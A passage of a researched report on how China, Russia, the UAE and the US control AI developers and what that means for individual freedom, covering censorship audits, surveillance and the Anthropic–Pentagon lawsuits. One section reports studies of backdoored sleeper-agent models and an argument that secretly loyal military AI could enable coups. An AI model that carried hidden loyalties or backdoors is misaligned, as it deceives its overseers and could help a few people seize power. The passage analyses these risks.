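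The Measures describe those answers only loosely. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of virtues, and bans content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. It also bans discrimination and protects privacy, much as a democratic law might. Article 9 makes the provider legally responsible, as the producer, for whatever the model writes. A provider that finds illegal content must stop the output, correct the model by further training or other means, and report it to the authorities. It must also act against customers who use the service for illegal activities, keep the records and report them. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data and algorithms, and officials can order technical measures against foreign services that break the rules.

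Nobody can say exactly what harms the nation's image, so a cautious company will block more than the rules require. But Article 2 exempts research and any model that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train a model without asking the internet regulator. It has to file only when it wants to offer the model to the public there.

Officials have since added to these rules. From September 2025 providers have had to label AI-generated content with both visible marks and hidden data in the file. In December 2025 the regulator proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, which would require a person to take over the conversation if a user talked about suicide. An amended Cybersecurity Law brought AI into a national statute in January 2026. Most of these rules concern what users see. The American concern in June 2026, that a model might be too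 good at hacking, appears in Chinese rules mainly in the export controls that Beijing proposed that October.

### Shares and party branches

The Chinese state also holds golden shares, like the one the US government has in US Steel. In April 2021 an investor linked to the internet regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A similar investor took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in early 2023. Both companies now build leading models, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, but the state bought into subsidiaries that dealt with online content, not into their AI laboratories. A single director cannot outvote the other two but does learn what the board is planning. There is no public evidence that these directors have influenced model training.

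Communist Party branches are much more common. The party's constitution calls for one in any workplace with at least three party members, and Chinese company law requires companies to provide the conditions for the branch's activities. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. In a private company, the branch recruits members, runs study sessions and gives officials a contact inside the business, but it usually has no formal vote.

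ByteDance's history suggests that neither instrument is essential. In April 2018 the authorities ordered it to close a popular app for sharing jokes. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised, promised to strengthen party work and build official values into the company's technology, and said it would increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The threat to the rest of ByteDance's business was enough to secure these commitments three years before the state bought its 1% stake.

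### Chips and customers

American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, so whoever allots computing power has influence over the developers that need it. The Cairo Review reports that the agency overseeing China's largest state companies has pushed them to build more data centres and share open-source work. China's current five-year plan also calls for the government to buy computing services and for compute to be monitored and dispatched nationally. A developer that wants cheap public compute has a reason to work on what officials consider important, even if nobody orders it to.

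Chinese officials also influence which chips companies use. In September 2025 the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and later that year the government steered state-funded data centres towards Chinese chips. These measures help Huawei but can slow AI developers. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, but the company returned to Nvidia for training after persistent technical problems.

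The Chinese state is also a big customer. Many local governments installed DeepSeek's R1 model on their own servers in early 2025, and a national policy called "AI Plus" promotes AI in industry, science and public services. Procurement gives officials less power over a developer that earns its money from consumers or abroad. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved in the military-industrial complex, and contrasts them with Anthropic, which has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. But in January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on a trade blacklist for allegedly helping to modernise China's armed forces, which the company disputed.

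### What and who may leave

China has begun to restrict its AI specialists from moving abroad, an option open to an American researcher who objected to a government project. According to InternetUA (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, the authorities have limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the beginning of the year. By September the limits extended to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need permission for even a short trip. Bloomberg expects ambitious researchers to face a choice between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, before they are important enough to be restricted. If so, the limits may keep established experts in China but lead some future experts to leave.

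Chinese officials became more worried about losing talent after Meta bought Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, for $2 billion. Manus had already moved its headquarters to Singapore, but Beijing still made Meta undo the purchase, and did not need to own any of Manus to do so. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported a proposal for tighter oversight of foreign takeovers in AI.

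On 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the list has one part for technologies that nobody may export and a much longer part for those that companies may export only under restrictions. While the draft was open for public comment, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) required exporters to register before selling a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use there, or letting its owner come under foreign control. Exporters must state on the form who will receive the technology, what for and at what price.

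The draft would treat AI exports in four ways:

| Treatment | What it would apply to |
|---|---|
| Ban | Models trained on the state's most sensitive data; agents made for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work; AI that writes and mutates malicious code by itself |
| Permission needed | The largest or most capable models; models trained on "important" data; AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities; designs for AI chips |
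| Automatic licence | Open releases of AI technology; data centres that Chinese companies run abroad; having chips made abroad; joint research using foreign resources |
| No control | Use through an app, a website or an API; technology that is already public |

The thresholds for large models include two trillion weights, 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and abilities that rank among the world's top ten. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the first threshold, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). The controls would not apply to the Kimi K3 weights already available to download. Moonshot would need permission to install a successor of the same size privately on a German bank's servers, but could get an automatic licence to publish it for everybody, as long as it did not fall under the ban.

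The draft would control the transfer of the technology but not its online use, which is nearly the reverse of the June 2026 directive. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that this could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while officials see more of what the companies transfer.

Beijing had considered going further. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. TechRepublic also described a proposal to bar foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips designed by Chinese companies. By October the draft exempted online access and offered automatic licences to Chinese companies that have their chips made abroad.

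The companies probably influenced this change. The commerce ministry told journalists that it had listened to the main companies before drafting the list (Ifeng, 2026). The financial news site Wallstreetcn republished an account by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media channel linked to the state broadcaster, in which two lawyers who took part said that the text included many of the companies' suggestions. State media have an interest in presenting the government as responsive, but the change between July and October supports the lawyers' account. China's dependence on foreign chip factories was another good reason to drop the manufacturing ban.

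### Why Beijing steers private laboratories

A government that can already control companies in so many ways gains little from buying them. The Cairo Review argues that China also has reason to use its power over companies with restraint, because compulsion does not produce good models. The leading laboratories depend on elite engineers, quick product changes, commercial customers and competition between several cities. A nationalised laboratory might lose its best researchers and spend its time reporting to officials, and extra public compute might not make up for that. Chinese policy documents accordingly emphasise pay, movement of staff between companies and institutes, and support for private business, which a 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed.

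China's experience supports this. State companies also train models, and China Telecom has released several, but the Chinese models with the largest following abroad come from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. DeepSeek began as a hedge fund's side project and was not an official favourite before its success. A planner choosing a national champion in 2023 would probably have picked a more established company.

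The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harsher measures:

- One laboratory becomes indispensable and resists guidance, especially on military or security uses.
- A model causes a serious cyber, biological or political incident.
- War or a severe crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to compute.
- American or allied laboratories reach a dangerous capability while China still relies on private companies whose aims differ from the state's.
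- The leading laboratories depend on foreign data centres or investors to a degree that Beijing finds unacceptable.

Even then, according to the article, stricter licences, compulsory government access and partnerships with state companies would come before any formal seizure. The travel limits, the Manus decision and the export register increased state control in 2026 without changing who owns a laboratory. The condition about foreign data centres seems the least likely to lead to a takeover soon. The October draft would give automatic licences to Chinese companies that run their own data centres abroad, which suggests that officials would rather have the extra compute than keep all of it at home. The condition about the American lead is harder to dismiss, because Mythos's capabilities alarmed the same officials.

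More broadly, the article warns that China could gradually exert too much control over its private laboratories. Each new control would seem reasonable, but together they would drive out the talent and initiative that made the laboratories useful. Officials could at least debate and reverse a formal takeover, because it would be a visible decision.

### How much freedom the companies keep

Chinese developers still operate as commercial companies. They choose their products, undercut each other's prices and compete for staff. Z.ai and MiniMax sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes Yuyuan Tantian's assurance that AI companies "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual". Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the new system and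 published or licensed their technology abroad.

Open weights are the best evidence of this freedom. Once a company publishes a model, people abroad can remove its filters and retrain it, and Chinese officials cannot recall it. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) attributes the companies' international success to low prices and downloadable models, so the state has a commercial reason to tolerate the loss of control. It could stop tolerating future releases, however, and it now learns of them in advance through the register.

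Publishing weights does not prove that a developer is independent, either. Abu Dhabi's government-owned Technology Innovation Institute released its Falcon models openly in 2023. Russia's state-controlled Sberbank published the weights of a model with about 700 billion parameters in late 2025.

Large Chinese companies also know how quickly the government can take away their freedom. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. The listing would have raised at least $34 billion. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulators in a speech the previous month. Ant did not fight the decision in court, and it reorganised its business as the regulators wanted.

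### Russia and the United Arab Emirates

Two companies dominate Russian AI. The state owns just over half of Sberbank, which develops the GigaChat models. Yandex, the country's main search company, is private, but the Kremlin has had some control over it for years. In 2009 Yandex sold Sberbank a golden share for one euro, which allowed the bank to veto the sale of a large stake. A foundation with seats for state-linked institutions took over this role in 2019. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Yandex's Dutch parent company wanted to leave Russia, and in 2024 it sold the Russian business to a group of local managers and investors for about $5.4 billion. The government had to approve the sale and made Yandex's foreign shareholders accept a discount of at least 50% on the market value, although the state was not the buyer. An American owner facing a government takeover could ask a court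 for full market value.

Russia also controls the network that its developers use. A 2019 "sovereign internet" law requires telecom operators to install state equipment that can filter or slow traffic, and lets the communications regulator take central control of the network in an emergency. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in Russia, so Sberbank and Yandex face little legal competition from American companies. Despite this protection, they are not technologically independent. Yandex disclosed in 2025 that it had started training one of its main models from Alibaba's open Qwen weights. The government has firm control over Russian developers, but they are well behind the American and Chinese leaders and short of advanced chips.

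In the United Arab Emirates, one family controls ownership, regulation and national security. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42, the country's leading AI company, and MGX, a state-backed fund that has invested in OpenAI. The government bans political parties, and the national assembly can only advise. Hardly anyone could make G42 refuse a request from the security services, whatever its articles of association say.

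Foreign suppliers restrict the Emirates more than domestic institutions do. G42 needs American chips, which require American export licences. To win Washington's trust, it removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments. In 2024 Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion stake in G42 and took a seat on its board. The United States can therefore make demands of G42 that no Emirati court or newspaper could, but it uses this power for its own security, not to protect people in the Emirates.

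### When a company cannot say no

The Russian state owns a majority of Sberbank, while the Chinese state owns 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and none of Moonshot. These stakes are a poor guide to what officials can make a developer do. Ownership matters more in the United States, where a private company can resist the government. A court made Truman return the steel mills he had seized. A customer sued over the June 2026 directive, and members of Congress from both parties questioned it within a week. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon and stayed in business, though it suffered for refusing. Chinese companies can sue government agencies too, but the Communist Party supervises the courts, controls the press and chooses the legislature, so a developer that lost its registration would have no independent institution to hear a political complaint.

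Ownership still determines who receives the profits, who pays for failed projects and how much researchers can earn, so the Chinese government cares about keeping the country's AI laboratories private. Private ownership does much less to protect a developer that officials have decided to stop, or the users whose records that developer must hand over.

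## What does state control of AI do to individual freedom in those countries?

AI can help the governments of China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates identify people cheaply, censor chatbot answers and spread propaganda. It may also let them rely on fewer police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. Economists have measured how facial recognition affects protest in China, and several teams have tested what Chinese and Russian chatbots refuse to discuss, but researchers know much less about propaganda tailored to individuals.

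### Finding people cheaply

Watching a whole population used to take an enormous staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million people. Facial recognition replaces some of that labour with cameras and software that compares each face with a database. In 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang, in north-east China, ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people, enough for most of the province.

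Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found the contract among almost three million Chinese government purchases from 2013 to 2019. They compared purchases by local police and security agencies with 9,267 protests, public demands and threats of unrest that news media reported between 2014 and 2020. Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), purchases rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

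It is harder to tell whether the technology worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. The economists used the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on what the police own. When the weather favoured protest, places where police had more facial recognition saw less unrest than other places. An increase of one standard deviation in the technology reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and by at least half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras without the software made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also made no difference, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects better-run local governments.

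The estimate is imprecise, and two of its four versions are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Beraja and colleagues also say that AI is not yet the main reason for China's political stability. Still, this is unusually direct evidence that AI helps an authoritarian government prevent protest, and the technology involved is much simpler than today's frontier models.

China also sells these tools abroad. The same economists report in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025) that it exports substantially more surveillance AI than other countries do. Autocracies and weak democracies are the most likely to buy it, especially after domestic unrest. In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern in imports of AI from the United States or of other advanced technology from China. The purchases coincide with a wider decline in the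 buyers' political institutions, but they need not have caused it, since a government that is cracking down on protesters may well buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time.

### Assistants that refuse

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases a hundred times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and DeepSeek's refused about 36% of the time. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

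Some of the answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu point out that such answers do most harm to people who know little about the subject. A student who has just come across Liu's name, for example, may not spot the error.

The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot fully explain the gap on sensitive ones. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation is the cause. The only Chinese model in their sample that predates the rules of August 2023 refused least, but it also came from academic research, which may have made its developers less cautious.

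Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, looked more closely at what triggers a refusal. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the names of the cities and the government. Some requests asked for help in expressing an opinion and others for help in organising people. These are the shares that the models refused in English:

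| Type of request | Four Chinese models | Four US models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86% | 23% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| Set in a fictional place | 29% | Under 1% |
| Expressing an opinion (all places) | 33% | Under 1% |
| Organising other people (all places) | 60% | 15% |

Moonshot's Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when asked about Chinese cities, it declined and recommended official channels.

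The Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organise people in *support* of the government, compared with 24% of requests to express support. This resembles what political scientists found on Chinese social media in the early 2010s, when censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models are less selective than those censors, as they refused 42% of requests to criticise a government even when the user was not trying to organise anyone. Three of the four correctly distinguished criticism from organising about 95% of the time when asked to classify the requests, so a failure to understand the difference does not explain the refusals. The refusals may reflect developers' caution, since officials can punish them for allowing too much, though Liu and colleagues cannot rule out an effect of the training data.

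The 86% figure comes from requests in English, so it is a poor guide to what a user in Shanghai would experience. The difference between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was 62 percentage points in English but about 20 in Chinese, partly because the models dodged 23% of requests in Chinese without openly refusing them, compared with 2% in English. The American results also show that factors other than Chinese law can make a model cautious about China.

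Russian assistants have had less scrutiny. For *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in the six official UN languages. They found some censorship in models from every region, mostly aimed at the developer's home audience, but Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT stood out for outright refusals.

The Russian government is not always satisfied when chatbots refuse to answer political questions. In 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions*, the head of the presidential human rights council complained that Russian assistants would not discuss the status of occupied eastern Ukraine or the massacre of civilians in Bucha. Yandex's assistant, Alice, has since become more likely to answer, at least in Russian. A researcher writing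 in The Kyiv Independent tested six major AI models on seven well-documented facts about the war. Alice endorsed Kremlin claims in 86% of its Russian answers and refused 86% of the questions in English. The percentages are rough because there were so few questions, but the difference between the languages is large.

Some of this censorship happens outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) shows DeepSeek's online service returning the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Downloading the weights avoids that kind of filter, but not the behaviour the model learned in training. In *iva's Shortform*, a blogger describes putting 21 sensitive questions in Russian to the downloadable GigaChat 3, which refused only three and gave answers biased towards the Russian state to another three. Alibaba's Qwen gave pro-government answers to 19 of 21 questions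 on Chinese topics. The test was quick and used another AI model as the judge, but it suggests that downloading the weights may help Russian users more than Chinese ones.

### Propaganda in the training data

A government can influence models that it neither owns nor regulates. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for Chinese state media in a large public collection of web text that developers can use for training. About 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents closely matched articles that the state had scripted or selected, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other websites had copied the text.

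The researchers then trained a small Meta model on more of these scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The original called China an autocracy, while a version trained on more of the articles called it a democratic country.

Commercial models show a similar bias. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers about China in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. On other subjects, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, as expected by chance. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, the models also tended to give more favourable answers about governments that control the media more tightly. The method cannot cover the Emirates, because Arabic is the main language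 of many countries.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues cannot trace a particular answer to a particular article. They think the influence has so far been unintentional, but they warn that governments now have a reason to fill the web with freely available text. They did not test propaganda tailored to each reader using personal information. A state with access to people's conversations with an assistant would have plenty of material for that, since users discuss their health, money and family quarrels.

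### Needing fewer people

Repression has always depended on people who might refuse to take part. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him and he went to prison, so his refusal changed little. But a government that relies on its officers has to worry that many of them will refuse at once.

AI reduces the number of people a government has to rely on. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired significantly fewer officers a year after buying AI, and that a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. Some of the officers the departments did not hire would have dealt with traffic and burglary, so the figures do not show how many people the state still needs to put down a protest.

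Iran's experience in 2026 suggests that a government still needs many people to carry out repression. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the latest internet survey by the US non-profit Freedom House, reports that the authorities killed thousands of people during the January protests and imprisoned around 50,000. Software can help find protesters, but soldiers and prison guards carried out the killings and imprisonment. A government could do without them only if machines also took over the use of force.

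### Cutting off the alternatives

Censorship in one assistant matters less if people can consult another. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. Its citizens can still choose from many services, but every one has had to satisfy the same regulator. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, 611 were registered by November 2025.

Data localisation rules, which require companies to keep data inside the country, can have a similar effect. Russia has required this for its citizens' personal data since 2015, and blocked LinkedIn the following year for not complying. Apple complied with China's version in 2018 by handing its Chinese customers' online storage to a company owned by a provincial government. Users therefore either lose the foreign service or keep it with their data more easily accessible to their own authorities. A European rule on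 data storage may have similar wording, but a European user can challenge the police in an independent court.

The United Arab Emirates long blocked voice calls on WhatsApp and Skype, which helped make an app called ToTok popular there in 2019. That December, *The New York Times* reported that American officials believed Emirati intelligence was using ToTok to spy on people. ToTok, which had links to G42, denied this.

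Russia has gone further by deciding which services keep working when it shuts down the internet. In September 2025 it created a register of approved services that includes state media and the state-owned messenger Max. In February 2026 a new law let the security service order a shutdown once the president issues a decree. Moscow had 19 days of mobile internet restrictions in March, and officials reportedly told providers to bar people who used virtual private networks (VPNs), which can get around blocks. During the May shutdowns, people reported that even approved websites were unavailable.

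Western governments and companies contribute to this isolation. Euronews (2026) reports that European sanctions and regulatory measures have significantly restricted Russians' access to Western models. A dissident in Moscow who cannot open an account with an American developer is as cut off as if the Russian government had blocked the service. American export controls on access to models could cut off people in other countries too. Open weights are a partial remedy. Anyone with a good laptop can run a small open model offline, but the best open models need dozens of specialised chips.

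### How much of the repression comes from AI?

Freedom was declining long before chatbots appeared. Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline, These Basic Freedoms Have Been Hit Hardest* (2026) finds that 2025 was the twentieth consecutive year of decline, with conditions worsening in 54 countries and improving in 35. Internet freedom has fallen for 16 years. In the year to May 2026, it worsened in 16 of the 38 countries in Vesteinsson's survey and improved in eight. The survey dropped 34 countries after the previous edition, so these counts are not comparable with earlier ones.

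Freedom House warned in 2023 that AI would make surveillance and censorship faster and cheaper (Taipei Times, 2023). In the 2026 survey, however, AI plays a small part in the worst cases. Iran had the largest decline after the authorities cut most people off from the internet for about 88 days, the longest national shutdown the survey has recorded. They later sold access to the global internet at five times the normal price to customers who accepted surveillance. Both measures required control of the network but not a frontier model.

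This kind of repression does not require state ownership either. Private companies developed much of the facial recognition that Chinese police bought, and private companies everywhere collect data that a government might want. Democracies also use digital surveillance against protesters. Vesteinsson reports that US federal agencies extensively monitored online activists who mobilised against immigration raids in Minnesota. Freedom House found in its previous edition that internet freedom fell in half of the 18 countries it rated Free, including Germany and the United States. But Americans can still take the government to court and sometimes win. Judges have paused most of the state laws that would impose age checks on social media, largely on free-speech grounds.

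AI probably strengthens repression where a government already faces few limits. The protest study supports this for facial recognition in China. The chatbot audits show that censorship has spread to a new medium, but they do not measure whether people know less or protest less as a result.

### What nationalisation would add

Kyrgyzstan shows what a government can gain by nationalising a technology company. In July 2025 the government took over the telecommunications company ElKat, and the president ordered all internet providers to send their international traffic through it. The state can now watch or block all of that traffic at a single point. The monopoly was supposed to last a year, but in August 2026 the authorities proposed extending it. Ownership made ElKat easy to direct, but the government gained most of its new power by forcing other providers to use it.

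China would gain less from buying its AI developers, because it can already make them censor answers and hand over records. Ownership could still give officials access to users' conversations without a separate demand each time. It would also weaken the companies' commercial reasons to please customers and publish model weights. If the government also merged the developers, users could no longer switch to a model that refuses less.

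Ownership itself may not make much difference to users. In Russia, GigaChat belongs to a state-controlled bank and Alice to a private company, yet both censor their answers.

Nationalisation could even make the state's surveillance tools less effective. Within two years of their first police contract after local unrest, Chinese facial-recognition companies were producing about 49% more software than before, for both government and commercial customers. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. A state laboratory with a guaranteed buyer would have less reason to improve its products. Citizens might therefore gain a little privacy, at least until the government went back to private suppliers.

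## Could nationalisation weaken freedom in a democracy?

An American developer can refuse a government request, but in practice a Chinese or Russian one cannot. Nationalisation would take that ability away. How much this would endanger people's freedom depends on who else could still refuse or block an order, and there may be fewer of them because of AI.

### Fewer people to say no

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They mean AI that outperforms the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks. They point out that today even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out decisions. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, relied on soldiers in December 2024, when he declared martial law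 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag lawmakers out, but the troops did not do so, and the lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law.

A leader whose army consisted largely of AI systems loyal to him would not have to persuade anyone. This could happen without a state project, because private companies can also sell AI to the armed forces. But a private supplier can insist that its systems obey the law rather than one individual. In a state project, the president's appointees would decide whom the systems obey.

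The loyalty could also be secret. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A chief executive might use similar methods to make military AI secretly loyal to him, and models that help build their successors could pass the loyalty on. State ownership would make this harder for a chief executive, since officials could inspect his work, but easier for a president, who would be in charge of both the builders and the inspectors.

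The last part of the argument is that if only a few people can use the most capable systems, their opponents have to use weaker systems to detect a plot and defend their networks. A single national project would create this imbalance by design. A private company could also create it by getting far ahead of its rivals.

Davidson, interviewed for Wiblin's *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), also describes elected leaders seizing power without military force, by using AI to dismantle checks and balances. This route is the most relevant to nationalisation, because such a leader would already have lawful control of the project and could present each step as ordinary government business.

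The argument is a forecast, and governments still need many people to carry out repression, as Iran's did in 2026. A plotter would also need AI that reliably obeyed him, which no developer can yet guarantee. AI soldiers might refuse illegal orders more consistently than human soldiers if they were trained to. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who decides what military AI may do, which the US government and Anthropic fought over in 2026.

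### Anthropic against the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not shut down a model once the military had it.

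In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. For example, American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model might be able to study all of this data, which no human staff could do.

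Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's restrictions would have limited the department little in practice. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a supplier having any veto at all.

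On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created with enemy sabotage in mind, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later noted that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designations followed in early March, under two laws. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

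Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Congress had given the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sole power to review decisions under one of the laws. The courts disagreed:

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law used against Anthropic | A defence procurement law (section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
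| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive |
| Did the government punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, it acted on a refused contract term |

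Lin found the government's evidence thin. It rested on a four-page memo by Michael, and officials had backed away from the memo's main claim, that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation. They instead cited a lack of trust, which they blamed partly on the company's criticism of them in the press.

The appeals court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, so the lack of a remote off switch did not settle the matter. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant under the 2018 law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), it also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained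 model could stop working during an operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, while the appeals court's keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings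 that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The Pentagon had a reasonable complaint. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, argues that the armed forces cannot plan around a vital supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin's ruling allows, but a much weaker reason to forbid unrelated businesses from dealing with the company.

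### If the state had owned Anthropic

If the government had owned Anthropic, Hegseth would not have needed to set a deadline. An official could have ordered the removal of both restrictions, possibly without the public finding out. The Pentagon quickly reached a deal with OpenAI instead, so Anthropic's refusal mattered mostly because it forced the government to defend its position in public and in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of their competitor. In a single national project, they and Anthropic's staff would all have worked for the government they were criticising.

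Individual employees of a state developer could still object. US law protects most federal workers who refuse to break the law, but the Pentagon was asking for uses it considered lawful. Its main rule on autonomous weapons is an internal directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A defence secretary can rewrite that directive without Congress's approval.

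Public ownership might give citizens one new protection, because the US Constitution restrains the government but generally not private companies. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that the passenger railway Amtrak counted as part of the government for free-speech purposes, because the government had created it and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Users of a state-owned model might likewise be able to sue under the First Amendment over political censorship, which they cannot do against OpenAI. However, the courts might treat the model's answers as the government's own speech, which the First Amendment does not restrict.

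David Sacks, the critic of Senator Sanders's plan, worries that a government could decide what AI tells people. In an October 2025 interview with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, while he was the White House's AI adviser, he said the danger was more like *1984* than *The Terminator*, with AI distorting its answers and rewriting history to suit the people in power. He was criticising Democratic regulation of private companies, but the warning applies more strongly to a company that the government owns. It also applies to his own side, because in July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. That order covers only what the government buys, but a government that owned a developer could apply the same standards to the models everyone else uses.

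### Are private owners more dangerous?

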